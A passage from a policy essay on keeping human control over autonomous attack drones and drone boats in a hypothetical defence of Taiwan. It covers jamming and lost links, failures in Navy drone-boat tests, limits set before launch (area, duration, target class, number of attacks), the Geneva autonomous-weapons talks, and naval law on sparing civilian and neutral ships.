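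Such drones were rare in 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them that year, about half of one per cent of the nearly two million drones it built. In March 2025 Breaking Defense reported an estimate that the army wanted AI guidance on at least half of that year's purchases, or about a million drones. By 2026 CSIS described target recognition and help with navigation as routine in Ukraine, but said that nobody had yet fielded a drone that does the whole job by itself. Russia had come closest with a model called the V2U.

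The software has a limited role, and Institute for the Study of War (2025) analysts list homing, target lock and terminal guidance among the predictable, specific tasks that suit small machine-learning models. Automatic recognition, which used to work at about 300 m, now works at 1 km on average in combat and at 2 km in good conditions. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 1 km in 36 seconds and 2 km in 72, so it may fly without its operator for about a minute. CSIS found that people still made the decisions to engage and could override the autonomous functions. Ukraine has therefore shown that operators can still choose the target even if jamming then cuts them off for the last minute of the attack.

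A fibre-optic cable instead keeps the operator connected all the way to the target. Robotics Press reports that Russian fibre-optic drones have got past electronic defences and pushed Ukraine towards shooting them down with interceptor drones. Fibre may be the most promising link for human control near a beach, because the operator can still abort a few metres from the craft.

### What does not carry over to the sea

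Over open water, drones would probably need small radar seekers instead of the cameras used in Ukraine. Ukrainian operators check a target by looking at it, but a small radar would show an operator a blob with a size and a position. Even with an unjammed link, the operator might have little information for judging the target.

Ukrainian drones usually lose contact with their operators within a couple of kilometres of the target, whereas a drone heading for the outer layer could lose contact tens of kilometres short of it, before anyone has chosen a ship. Hitting a moving target seems a smaller worry. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reports that Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks, but a ship is larger and slower and has no trees to hide behind.

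Ukraine has also had years to adapt to jamming, while Admiral Paparo's campaign would last one month. According to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, one Estonian team's carefully tuned device was obsolete within three months, and the team went on to develop a system that navigates by camera when every radio and satellite signal is jammed. American drones would first face the best Chinese jammers in the opening raid, and the drones' makers might not finish a fix before the fighting ended.

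Ukraine's long-range drones are the nearest equivalent to the weapons in the outer layer, and they do much worse than the small ones. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* takes its figure from RUSI, a British defence think tank. Pettyjohn and Campbell assume that 25 of every 100 drones will hit a ship. If only 10 did and the rest of their calculation stayed the same, their raid of 100 drones would damage one ship instead of two or three. The 10 per cent figure reflects losses of every kind, including those to guns and missiles, so it doesn't measure the effect of jamming alone.

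The Black Sea, however, offers the best wartime evidence that human control can survive jamming over open water. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the Ukrainian sea drones that had effectively neutralised Russia's fleet there were primarily remote-controlled. Operators kept their links to boats far out at sea, even though Russia is good at jamming. The large caveats are that Ukraine could choose when to attack and that Russia hasn't knocked out the commercial satellites on which Ukraine relies. In the wargames, China's opening moves include an attack on satellites.

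### The drone boats off California

Reuters reports that the United States wants a fleet of boats that can move in swarms without human command, at up to a few million dollars each, compared with about $250,000 for a Ukrainian boat. Such autonomy is harder to achieve than remote control, and the Navy's tests of these boats went wrong repeatedly in 2025.

*Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026) draws on internal Navy documents to describe an April 2025 test off California, in which the Navy ran uncrewed boats and flying drones together. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, struggled to carry the data needed to control them all, even though no enemy was interfering. A Navy safety report blamed "multiple-vehicle load" and also faulted radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat. A hellscape raid would put far more vehicles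 on the network at once.

Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, a blog post that relays *Wall Street Journal* reporting, reports that a software failure in May caused about 30 boats running Anduril's Lattice to reject their inputs and automatically idle. Crews spent the night towing them in and finished at nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. The failure was safe in that idle boats don't attack anyone, but it would also leave them unable to stop a fleet.

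A working link can start a weapon by accident as well as stop one. During a test at around the same time, a boat made by BlackSea Technologies suddenly accelerated and a support boat capsized, throwing its captain into the water. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled*, which quotes a longer account, traces this to an operator on the dock who had mistakenly sent a message that released the lock on the boat's autonomous mode. The boats now have a physical button as well.

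In July a boat stalled, and another hit it and vaulted over its deck. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that this collision and the towing accident both resulted from software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. The Defense Innovation Unit later paused a contract of nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of that software.

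The closest thing to a lost-link test was an accident in August, when a worldwide Starlink outage left two dozen boats drifting off California and halted operations for almost an hour. In an hour, a landing ship at 15 knots covers nearly 28 km of the 40 km outer layer. Neither Reuters article mentions a jammer in any of these tests, and there seems to be no public record of how the boats behave when deliberately jammed.

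Anduril argued in its reply to the press that tests are meant to produce failures. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* reports that the company runs thousands of tests a year and says it fails "a lot". Replicator bought both the Altius and the Ghost-X. One complaint concerns combat, though. OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists vulnerability to electronic warfare among the company's failures and mentions deployment in Ukraine. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it deserves some caution.

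Other tests went well. In June 2025 engineers at NIWC Atlantic, a Navy research centre, launched a boat called the Lightfish from South Carolina to show that they could command it across the Atlantic, handing control between regional headquarters. *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (Seapower, July 2026), a company press release, described a seabed sonar whose contact reached a Navy operator's screen within seconds. Peacetime links can evidently be long and fast, but both tests involved few vehicles, and the sonar was a fixed sensor, not a moving weapon.

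### What the Pentagon bought

The software that the Pentagon ordered for Replicator in November 2024 gives some idea of what its planners expected. The Pentagon hired seven companies for two projects, and Indo-Pacific Command was a partner in both, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon picks programmers to connect its Replicator drone swarms* (2024).

The first project, ORIENT, aims to keep communication links working. The Defense Innovation Unit chose Viasat, Aalyria, Higher Ground and IoT/AI from 119 applicants, and DefenseScoop reports that their task was to make command and control more resilient. Aalyria says the software connects long-distance communications to local meshes of drones so that Replicator can keep working in "disrupted, low-bandwidth" conditions. The unit's decision to fund this work suggests that it expects the network to be degraded but thinks part of it can be preserved.

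The second project, Autonomous Collaborative Teaming (ACT), aims to do without the links. It drew more interest than ORIENT, with 165 proposals from 132 companies, according to Breaking Defense, and the contracts went to Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero. Anduril's software is supposed to coordinate thousands of systems where both communications and satellite navigation are denied, according to ASDNews' *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy for Replicator Systems* (2024). L3Harris (2024) similarly promised a trustworthy system for contested environments. The Defense Innovation Unit paused L3Harris's contract nine months later.

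The Pentagon would probably want ACT even if it expected to keep people in contact with the drones, because software that lets drones divide up the work saves an operator's time even when the link is perfect. So ACT doesn't prove that the Pentagon has given up on contact. Buying both ACT and the means to keep people in contact looks like a hedge by people who didn't know how much of the network would last. But the hedge doesn't cover the case where the mesh between the drones survives and the link out of it doesn't. ACT would then keep the drones fighting as a group, with nobody outside able to see or correct what they are doing.

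Accounts of hellscape assume that communications will survive jamming. The attack that Naval News sketches depends on the Project Overmatch network continuing to work. The outlet also mentions a company's idea for ocean buoys that could recharge drones and relay their data, and it calls for drones to fill the gaps when satellites and crewed aircraft can't see.

Overmatch faces a problem even without Chinese interference. CSIS points out that it is the Navy's version of a project that the Air Force and the Army are each building separately, while the Marines are working from yet another starting point. A drone might therefore keep its signal and still have no way to send a picture to an available officer in another service.

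### How much might survive

The strongest reason to expect satellite links to partly survive is that Starlink has close to 10,000 satellites in low orbit, and China would have to destroy a great many before the gaps became serious. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, who studies autonomous warfare, told Jeans that the benefits of a cheap service available everywhere outweigh the risk of an outage. The Pentagon's chief information officer said the department uses several resilient systems. Jamming can also interfere with the jamming fleet's own communications, and a ship that transmits at high power reveals its position.

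But one company, SpaceX, controls most of those satellites. Reuters has reported that its owner, Elon Musk, unexpectedly cut off Starlink for Ukrainian troops as they tried to retake territory. In 2024 a member of Congress wrote to him about claims that SpaceX was withholding service from American troops in Taiwan, which the company disputed. Jeans could not establish whether the troops have had service since. Even if Chinese jammers can't cut the satellite links, a software fault at SpaceX or a decision by Musk could.

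A mesh network improves the odds of keeping contact, because any drone that reaches a satellite or relay can pass messages for the rest. Suppose each of ten drones has a 20 per cent chance of getting through. If those chances were independent, there would be an 89 per cent chance that at least one got through. The true figure is lower because one jammer would affect all ten drones, but it should still be well above 20 per cent.

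A weak link also preserves some kinds of control better than others. Live video at 2 megabits a second from 100 drones needs 200 megabits a second. One 100-kilobyte picture from each drone, spread over three minutes, needs less than half a megabit a second. A single order to stop the whole raid needs a few hundred bits. So as a link degrades, operators first lose the ability to approve each target from video, and later from still pictures. The ability to call off the raid could last longest, provided that the drones can still receive. With the jammers near the fleet, drones have more trouble receiving than sending.

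Lost links also limit how many operators a raid can use. Suppose that jamming leaves 30 of the 100 drones in a raid with a usable link, and that all of them find ships within the same three minutes. Ten operators, each taking a minute per drone without pausing, could check all 30. An eleventh would have nothing to do, and the other 70 drones would have no operator. The number of drones people can check depends on whichever runs out first, working links or operators' time. Commanders would have to choose a lost-link setting for all 100 before launch, because they couldn't know which 30 would stay in contact.

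## Human control through limits set before launch

If jamming cuts off 70 of the 100 drones in a raid, the only human control left over those 70 comes from decisions made before launch. The argument's fourth premise is that such decisions can't adequately replace approval or supervision. Whether that is true depends partly on whether the weapons can tell invasion ships from other ships, which is a separate problem, and partly on whether a commander can give an order that will still be right when the weapon finds a target. Giving such an order is quite possible for a drone that flies for half an hour, but very hard for an underwater vehicle that waits for days.

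### How a limit travels with the weapon

A commander can limit the area of an attack, its duration, the class of target and the number of attacks. Each limit needs something on board to enforce it, and some limits are more reliable than others.

To enforce an area limit, the drone compares its position with a stored boundary. This requires no link to the operator, but it does require an accurate position, and the fleet will be jamming GPS. If the drone instead estimates its position from its speed and heading, the error grows as it flies. With an error of, for illustration, 5 per cent of the distance flown, the drone could be 4 km from its estimated position after 80 km. To be sure of staying inside a box of 20 km by 30 km, it would have to treat the outer 4 km on every side as out of bounds, leaving 264 of the 600 square kilometres.

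A limit on duration is easier to enforce, because a cheap clock works under any amount of jamming. A limit on the number of attacks is easier still for one-way drones. Each can attack only once, so a commander who launches 100 has authorised at most 100 attacks. A boat that carries several rockets needs a software counter to enforce the limit.

The class of target that humans can set before launch depends on what the sensor can measure. Some underwater vehicles could recognise a ship by its magnetic field or engine noise. But the radar seekers that Pettyjohn and Campbell want for the drones would lock onto any ship, so the drones couldn't be limited to attacking landing ships.

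Diplomats have arrived at the same four limits. Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. The draft that their expert group had reached by December 2025, CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), would have states restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

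The Pentagon's 2023 directive names only time and area as limits, but it leaves room for others, which could include target class and number. The 2012 edition limited only time, as Paul Scharre notes in his annotated copy of the 2023 text for CNAS (2023). But the Pentagon also softened the testing requirement. Tests once had to "ensure" that a weapon would stay within the limits, and now they have to "provide sufficient confidence" that it will.

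### The any-ship rule

In the outer layer, Pettyjohn and Campbell drop the limit on target class almost entirely and let weapons attack any ship they meet. Picking out destroyers and amphibious ships would require live tracks of individual ships and long-range communications, and they think Taiwan shouldn't count on having either. They accept that this approach wastes weapons.

The commander therefore decides whether the ships in a certain stretch of water are the invasion fleet and, if so, orders attacks on whatever is there. Giving such an order is more like laying a minefield than firing at a ship. The attack drones would have a range of at least 300 km so that they could approach by roundabout routes and then circle at the edge of the area while they search.

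The rule also covers the defenders' own vessels. Taiwanese drone boats would be attacking in the same waters, and the published design includes nothing to stop a radar-guided drone from hitting them. The commander would have to use kill boxes to separate the boats and drones by area or time.

The order is even less specific for the underwater vehicles that let the first few ships pass before attacking. An officer who sets the counter to five has decided to attack the fifth ship without knowing which ship that will be or when it will arrive.

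### Torpedoes, mines and missiles

Weapons that act alone after launch have existed for decades. Horowitz and Kahn, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, trace the idea to 1916, when John Hays Hammond Jr. invented a light-chasing "electric dog" and promised that the same principle would guide boats and torpedoes to their targets. Torpedoes that home on a ship's noise date from the Second World War. The US Navy's Cold War CAPTOR was a moored capsule designed to release a homing torpedo when it detected a submarine and to ignore surface ships. Anti-ship missiles such as the Harpoon switch on a radar near the target's expected position and attack what they find.

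Anti-ship missiles sometimes hit the wrong ship. On 25 May 1982 Argentine pilots fired two Exocets at what they hoped were major British warships and sank the merchant ship *Atlantic Conveyor*, apparently after decoys had drawn the missiles away from a frigate. Because such missiles already make the final choice of ship, the fact that drones would do the same is not enough reason to object to them.

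Horowitz and Kahn suggest asking how autonomous a weapon is, which they define as the discretion it has in selecting and engaging targets. A rough measure of that discretion is the number of ships in the area where a particular ship could now be.

Ships in reach = ships per square km × π × (ship's speed × time since its last known position)²

The search area grows with the square of the travel time, so a weapon that takes four times as long to arrive has sixteen times as much water to search. The table assumes 240 ships spread evenly over 2,400 square km of the outer layer, all able to make 15 knots and with unknown headings. Knowing the headings would shrink every area that depends on the ship's movement, but those weapons would still rank in the same order.

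| Weapon | Time it acts alone | Area in question | Ships in that area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpoon fired from 80 km | 6 minutes | 24 sq km | 2 or 3 |
| Homing torpedo fired from 10 km at 40 knots | 8 minutes | 44 sq km | 4 or 5 |
| One-way drone launched from 80 km | 24 minutes | About 390 sq km | About 39 |
| Drone hunting in a 20 km by 30 km box | Up to an hour | 600 sq km | 60 |
| One-way drone launched from 600 km | 3 hours | More than the whole layer | All 240 |
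| Torpedo mine that senses ships within 1 km | Weeks or months | 3 sq km | Whatever passes |

Harpoon missiles and torpedoes have little choice of target. The crew usually fires at one particular ship, and the weapon will probably hit that ship or one nearby. The crew can also correct many modern torpedoes through a trailing wire. A slow drone has much more choice of target, even though its software may be simpler than the missile's.

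A Harpoon that finds nothing runs out of fuel within minutes. A drone with the range of LUCAS can stay up for ten hours, which is too long to rely on fuel to end the attack, so its designers have to build in an expiry. Governments faced this problem with naval mines, and the Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines forbids drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. It also forbids torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing.

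The number of weapons also matters, because an error rate that goes unnoticed with a few missiles can produce regular mistakes in a drone campaign. On Pettyjohn and Campbell's assumptions, the 100 drones and 50 Harpoons in one raid score about 47 hits, and seven raids score about 330. If 2 per cent of those hits landed on ships that the commander would have wanted to spare, that would be six or seven such ships in one crossing. Argentina fired six Exocets in the whole Falklands War, and at the same error rate would have expected to hit no such ships.

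### The case that a limit is control

Horowitz told Schneider that American policy and law require a person to answer for the use of force, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or an autonomous drone. Given that, he thinks the question is whether the weapon works at least as well as the ones it replaces. He adds that commanders have a strong reason to insist on this, since their lives depend on weapons that work. He acknowledges that his argument rests on a belief that the Pentagon will follow its own rules.

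Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative American think tank, offers a more practical version in Blaze Media. He would give autonomous weapons the same three settings that air-defence crews already use. Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly. The commander picks the setting to suit the surroundings, and nobody asks permission for each shot. Thibeau would reserve the loosest setting for places where it is easy to tell friend from enemy. He includes the Taiwan Strait, assuming it would have little civilian traffic, but would have a person authorise each attack in downtown Tehran.

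The proposal would let investigators find out who was responsible, because each order has a name, a time and an officer who gave it. But the analogy to air defence is weaker than it looks. The people in an air-defence crew under "weapons free" may notice that something is wrong, and their commander can tighten the order by radio in seconds, whereas a drone that has lost contact keeps the status it had at launch.

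The any-ship rule is also looser than "weapons free", because a seeker that locks onto every ship can't make an exception for friendly ones. Thibeau justifies the loose setting partly by incoming missiles that outpace human reactions. That is a good reason to let a ship defend itself automatically, but it does little to justify a loose setting for a drone attacking a troopship, which will still be there five minutes later.

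Some governments share the general view. In September 2026, Türkiye's delegate told the expert group that human control doesn't have to be constant and direct at every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript. The delegate also wanted to allow weapons to perform functions within limits a person has authorised beforehand.

### The case that it is not

Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots campaign, describes autonomous weapons as selecting and engaging targets through sensor processing instead of human input. The three groups fear unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks and weaker accountability. In this view, a person who sets a kill box gives input about an area of sea but not about the people on any particular ship in it.

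According to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which looks after the treaties that protect people in war, stresses that autonomous weapons are unpredictable, unlike a bullet, whose path the shooter can foresee. It also says that nobody should ever hand life-and-death decisions to machines. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that at a consultation in January 2026 one delegation wanted to prohibit both unpredictable systems and those that don't allow meaningful human control.

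Unpredictability makes it harder to hold a commander accountable. It's fair to blame a commander for the sinking of any ship that was in the box during the hour it was open, because the order covered that. It's harder to blame the commander for a ship that a lost drone hit 10 km outside the box the next morning. So the objection has most force against weapons with loose limits, and much less against a short-lived weapon that stays where its commander sent it.

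Human Rights Watch and its partners want a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, so they don't reject every weapon that works this way. Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged governments in August to base negotiations on the Geneva text and to change it only to make it stronger. The December draft regulates autonomous weapons largely through limits on area, time, target type and number. The current disagreement is about how tight the limits must be, who checks them, and whether they should be legally binding.

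The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair said in a United Nations transcript. But on 21 November the treaty's review conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to binding rules, AP reports. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for blocking stronger language.

Setting limits before launch can also give the person deciding more time and information, an advantage that neither camp stresses. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute and almost no independent information. An officer who draws a kill box may have an hour, and can ask the intelligence staff, the coastguard and the diplomats what is in that water. In the outer layer, where an operator would see a radar blob, the officer may well make the better-informed decision. But the officer can't change that decision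 after launch, which matters in three situations.

### A fleet that turns back

If the Chinese fleet turned back 60 km from Taiwan, because of heavy losses or a deal between governments, its retreating warships would still be lawful targets. But the commander might badly want to stop the attack, because sinking a troopship on its way home could restart the war.

The limit on area alone prevents some attacks. At 15 knots the fleet crosses the 80 km line after 43 minutes, and any drone that arrives later finds the permitted area empty. But drones already on their way from 80 km off would arrive before then and attack.

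A short operating life is a better safeguard than a rule about the target's heading. Pettyjohn and Campbell write of strikes on any ship "approaching Taiwan", so a designer might try to program the weapon to attack only ships heading that way. A radar could probably measure heading, since a ship at 15 knots moves about 460 m in a minute. But a defender would also want to hit ships sailing away from Taiwan to fetch a second load of troops, and a captain could turn away when the raid appears and turn back once it has passed.

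This works only if the box lies close to Taiwan. If American planners drew their boxes across the whole Strait, a retreating fleet would stay inside them nearly all the way home.

### A ceasefire

Armies seldom stop fighting the moment they agree to. The armistice of 11 November 1918 took effect about six hours after the delegates signed it, and the Korean armistice of 1953 took effect twelve hours after. With a delay like that, a commander who stops launching when the agreement is signed can honor the ceasefire without a communications link to the weapons already in the air, provided they all expire before it takes effect.

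A Taiwanese drone that flies for 24 minutes and searches for an hour would be gone within an hour and a half of launch. An American drone that flies for three hours and searches for one would be gone after four. Without a timer, a drone launched just before an armistice was signed could circle until its fuel ran out, about ten hours later. That is longer than the roughly six hours between signing and ceasefire in 1918, but shorter than the twelve hours in Korea. If the governments agreed to an immediate ceasefire, even the Taiwanese drones could still attack after it began.

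The commander could also broadcast an order to stop. Chinese jammers might block it during the battle, but China would have good reason to turn them off once both sides wanted the ceasefire. The order would need a cryptographic signature, because otherwise the Chinese navy could transmit a fake one. The drones would also need a working receiver, which a designer might leave out to save money or to close off a route for hackers.

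Underwater vehicles are the worst case. One set to attack the fifth ship it detects might have counted only four when the war stops, and it would keep waiting. The fifth could be a hospital ship, or a minesweeper clearing the approaches under the ceasefire. The Department of Defense's directive excludes mines, so if officials classed such a vehicle as a mine, even the directive's loose requirement on time and area would not apply.

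### A month of raids

Each drone hunts for less than a month, so the risk in a month-long campaign is that officers keep launching new drones based on old information. In the first days, nearly everything moving towards Taiwan may belong to the invasion. Later, the traffic may include evacuees, relief ships, or neutral merchant ships on new routes, and the high-altitude drones that would have detected them may be gone.

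A commander can work out how old a picture is allowed to be:

Oldest acceptable picture = distance from the box to the nearest ship to be spared ÷ that ship's speed

If the nearest ship that should be spared is 30 km from the search box and makes 15 knots, it could be inside after 65 minutes. The age of the report at launch, the flight time and the search time must add up to less than that. A Taiwanese raid launched on a ten-minute-old report, with a 24-minute flight and a ten-minute search, totals 44 minutes and meets the limit. An American raid launched on a two-hour-old satellite picture, with a three-hour flight and an hour of searching, totals six hours. A ship could travel 167 km in that time, almost the width of the Strait, so the commander would have to know that no ship worth sparing was within that distance of the box.

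A brief contact during the flight would largely keep the limits from going out of date. The four corners of a new box and an expiry time fit into about 300 bits, plus a signature, so a link far too weak to send the pictures needed to approve a target could still deliver the update. If that message got through 100 km from the fleet, only half an hour of flight and the search would remain.

Officers also need to set the limits afresh for each raid. There would be few raids, perhaps nine in the month if the Pentagon had only 900 drones, so officers would be more likely to reuse an old box out of habit than for lack of time. Software updates raise a similar problem, because a manufacturer that improves the target recognition in the second week may change what the weapon attacks under the same order. The CCW GGE on LAWS draft forbids a system to change its own mission parameters significantly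 without human intervention, including through machine learning in the field. It would be sensible to require a commander's renewed approval for each new version of the software as well.

### When limits count as control

These cases suggest a standard for when a person really controls a weapon that nobody can reach:

1. A named commander sets the limits for one raid, and every further raid takes a new order.
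2. The information behind the order will still be good when the last weapon expires, by the calculation above.
3. The weapon allows for its own navigation errors and shuts down if it can't establish where it is.
4. The order names a class of target that the sensor can recognise. If the sensor only recognises ships, the commander has current grounds for treating every ship in the box as an enemy.
5. The number of attacks has a ceiling.
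6. The weapon makes itself harmless at a fixed time without being told, and sooner than the shortest notice at which the fighting might stop.
7. It keeps listening for a signed order to stop or to shrink the box, and only a person can enlarge it.

The Geneva draft calls for timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction or self-neutralisation, so a state could choose just one. A weapon needs both, because a timer can disable it after it loses contact with its operators, and an order can stop it if a ceasefire comes at short notice. Running out of fuel is not enough to make a weapon harmless, since a drone boat adrift with 180 kg of explosives and a live fuse is effectively a mine.

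Much of Pettyjohn and Campbell's outer layer could meet this standard. The Harpoons nearly do already, because they fly for only minutes. The attack drones and boats would need timers and receivers, which add little to the price. The fourth condition is the hardest for them to meet, because it depends on what else is afloat in the box.

The LUCAS drone, launched from hundreds of kilometres away, could count as under human control only if it received an updated attack area during the flight. If jamming blocked that message, the drone would have to ditch and the attack would again fail.

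The underwater vehicles that count ships fall short as described, because a ship count doesn't limit how long they stay active. Adding a timer would only partly solve this. At an illustrative speed of 4 knots, a vehicle needs about eight hours to travel 60 km, while the fleet needs about seven to cross from its nearest base. The vehicle would have to set out before the fleet and lie in wait, so its timer would have to run for perhaps a day, four times the notice that the armies had of the 1918 armistice. Defenders who want to use these vehicles would have to treat them as minefields, record where they are, and hand over the chart when the fighting stops.

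## Telling invasion ships from other ships

A commander who opens a kill box assumes that the ships inside it belong to the invasion. Will Thibeau, whose proposal for weapons hold, tight and free appeared in Blaze Media, calls the problem of telling ships apart in the Taiwan Strait "nearly trivial", because the targets are "large and militarily unambiguous" and few civilian ships would be there. He is mostly right about the merchant ships that pass through in peacetime, but the civilian ships that China would bring to the invasion are a harder problem.

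### The traffic that would leave

The Taiwan Strait is one of the world's busiest trade routes by value, but it has fewer ships than that might suggest. CSIS's *Troubled Straits* estimates that more than $2.4 trillion of goods passed through it in 2024, about 21 per cent of global maritime trade. *Ship crossings through global maritime passages*, a study by Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS), covers six passages including the Taiwan Strait. The busiest, the Strait of Dover, averaged about 1,300 crossings a week in 2023, so the Taiwan Strait averaged fewer than 186 a day. A ship takes about 14 hours to travel 400 km at 15 knots, so no more than about 110 would be passing through at any moment. If they were spread evenly, about four would be in the 2,400 square km that the earlier examples gave to the invasion fleet, or perhaps a dozen if that area included a shipping lane. The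 ONS count probably misses most small fishing boats.

Merchant ships also leave a war zone quickly. American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Argus Media's *Hormuz ship traffic down 94pc since Iran conflict began* (2026) reports that 50 tankers and 98 cargo ships passed through the Strait of Hormuz that day. The next day 3 tankers and 18 cargo ships did, a fall of 86 per cent in total traffic. S&P Global's *Vessel traffic through Strait of Hormuz fell to one transit March 12* (2026) reports a single transit on 12 March, and Windward's *Iran War Maritime Intelligence Daily* (2026) reports none on 14 March.

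But many of the ships that stopped crossing stayed nearby. On the first day S&P Global counted about 240 near the strait, and two weeks later Windward detected some 400 in the Gulf of Oman. Traffic also didn't stay at zero. In late April, The Nation (Thailand)'s *Hormuz traffic nearly stops as only five ships pass in 24 hours* (2026) reported five crossings in a day, down from about 140 before the war. At least one tanker seems to have crossed with its tracking signal off. Other ships announced their ownership to try to get through. Insurance Journal's *Strait of Hormuz Shipping Is at Near-Total Halt, JMIC Says* (2026) reports that the bulk carrier *Iron Maiden* left the strait signalling "CHINA OWNER", while a gas tanker broadcast that it was Muslim-owned and Turkish-operated.

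The Taiwan Strait should clear of civilian ships more easily than Hormuz. Ships can take a few extra days to sail around the east of Taiwan, as SupplyChainBrain notes, though typhoons make that route risky in season. Intelligence agencies would probably also see the invasion coming, and insurers would raise their prices before fighting began. Fishing boats and small coastal traders on the Chinese side have fewer alternatives, so more of them would stay.

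These favourable conditions apply to an invasion. A blockade would centre on merchant ships, and the Belfer Center expects American policymakers not to use fully autonomous weapons in one, except for tasks such as gathering intelligence or laying advanced smart mines.

### The civilian ships China would bring

China has been practising landings with civilian ferries and cargo ships. Army Recognition's *China converts civilian fleet into wartime force to support rapid Taiwan invasion* relays an investigation that used satellite images and ship tracking to find that such ships ran aground on a Guangdong beach and unloaded military vehicles onto the sand. Taiwan's defence ministry reports that China uses civilian vehicle ferries extensively for military transport, according to gCaptain's *Taiwan Military Practices Repelling a Chinese Assault From the Sea*. Defense Priorities' *Target Taiwan*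 (2025) describes a more scattered landing, in which infantry come ashore from small boats and civilian craft at beaches and minor ports.

China's fishing fleet is a larger problem. In *Which ships will be combatants in the Taiwan Strait?*, Haddick (2022) expects more than a thousand large Chinese naval targets by 2030, counting warships, coast guard cutters, militia vessels and cargo ships. Tens of thousands of small fishing boats might support them. China has equipped as many as 20,000 fishing boats and other small vessels to report what they see. Haddick expects Chinese commanders to use swarms of them as "clutter" to confuse American sensors. He argues that boats used this way would be lawful targets, and wants Washington to say so in advance. A commentator quoted in the Taipei Times (2025) said that Washington has already done so.

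CSIS analysts tried to distinguish militia boats from those that are just fishing by following the tracking signals of 315 Chinese fishing vessels and mapping where real fishing takes place, the Taipei Times reported in October 2025. That method needs a history of each boat's movements, which a drone meeting a boat for the first time lacks unless someone loads it before launch. A militia boat can also switch off its signal once the war begins.

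*The Selection Problem* (Loftus and Freymann, 2026) concludes that the allies' main difficulty would be choosing targets, not finding them. China could mix militia boats, ferries and merchant ships with hidden missiles, and the allies would have to risk either sinking civilian ships or letting threats through. The paper adds that America's allies would suffer most of the political damage from a mistaken strike.

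### When a merchant ship becomes a target

No single treaty covers the conduct of war at sea, so navies rely heavily on manuals. The best known is the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1995), which lawyers and naval experts wrote in a personal capacity. The US Naval War College publishes the newer *Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, now in its second edition. Neither manual binds governments. A 2023 Defense One article objects that San Remo includes rules that states don't follow in practice, and that it predates uncrewed warships. The *Newport Manual* is meant to restate only existing law.

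Under the San Remo Manual, a merchant ship is a civilian object unless it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Carrying troops, resupplying warships, laying mines or scouting for the enemy can each be enough. Sailing in a convoy with enemy warships can also be enough, whatever the ship's cargo. Neutral merchant ships can lose their protection in the same ways. The convoy rule is the strongest legal argument for the any-ship order, because nearly every merchant ship sailing with the invasion fleet would be a lawful target.

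Hospital ships, coastal rescue craft, passenger ships carrying only civilians, small coastal fishing boats, and ships that have surrendered keep their protection from attack, but they must stick to their innocent work and submit to inspection. A hospital ship that breaks these rules is still entitled to a warning, and a navy may attack it only as a last resort. If there is doubt about whether an exempt ship is helping the enemy, the attacker must presume that it isn't, whereas an any-ship seeker treats every ship as a target.

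*The Law of Naval Warfare and China's Maritime Militia* similarly concludes that the law protects fishing boats unless they become part of the enemy's naval force. It warns that the militia could erase the distinction between warships and civilian ships. China's survey ships also blur this distinction. War on the Rocks describes them as unarmed and crewed by civilians but useful to the military, and San Remo's exemption for scientific ships excludes those collecting data of likely military use.

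The law requires anyone who plans or orders an attack to take all feasible steps to learn whether protected ships are in the area and to limit the attack to military targets. They must also call it off once it becomes apparent that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Nobody can call off a drone that has lost its link, so the officer who sets the kill box has to take most of these precautions beforehand. The officer has some leeway under the "feasible" standard, because jamming limits what anyone can find out. The Pentagon has less, because it would have chosen the seeker years earlier. If the seeker can't tell a destroyer from a trawler, it is also harder to argue that the weapon was aimed at a specific military target, as the law requires.

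### What a declared zone changes

Thibeau's argument assumes a declared conflict zone, but declaring one gives no right to sink everything inside it. The San Remo Manual applies the same law inside and outside the zone, and requires the declaring state to publish the zone's limits and duration and to provide necessary safe passage for neutral ships. The Newport Manual likewise holds that even if Russia's exclusion zone in the Black Sea is lawful, Russia must spare civilian and neutral ships there that aren't military objectives. Co-author James Kraska describes this position in the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025).

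The manuals may differ more on which ships those are. In his summary, Kraska discusses a continuing debate over "war-sustaining" targets, which support the enemy's war economy without directly supporting its forces. He also says the second edition clarifies that proportionality, the rule against excessive harm to civilians, applies differently at sea than on land. A commander who reads "war-sustaining" broadly could attack a tanker bound for a Chinese port even if it had nothing to do with the landing.

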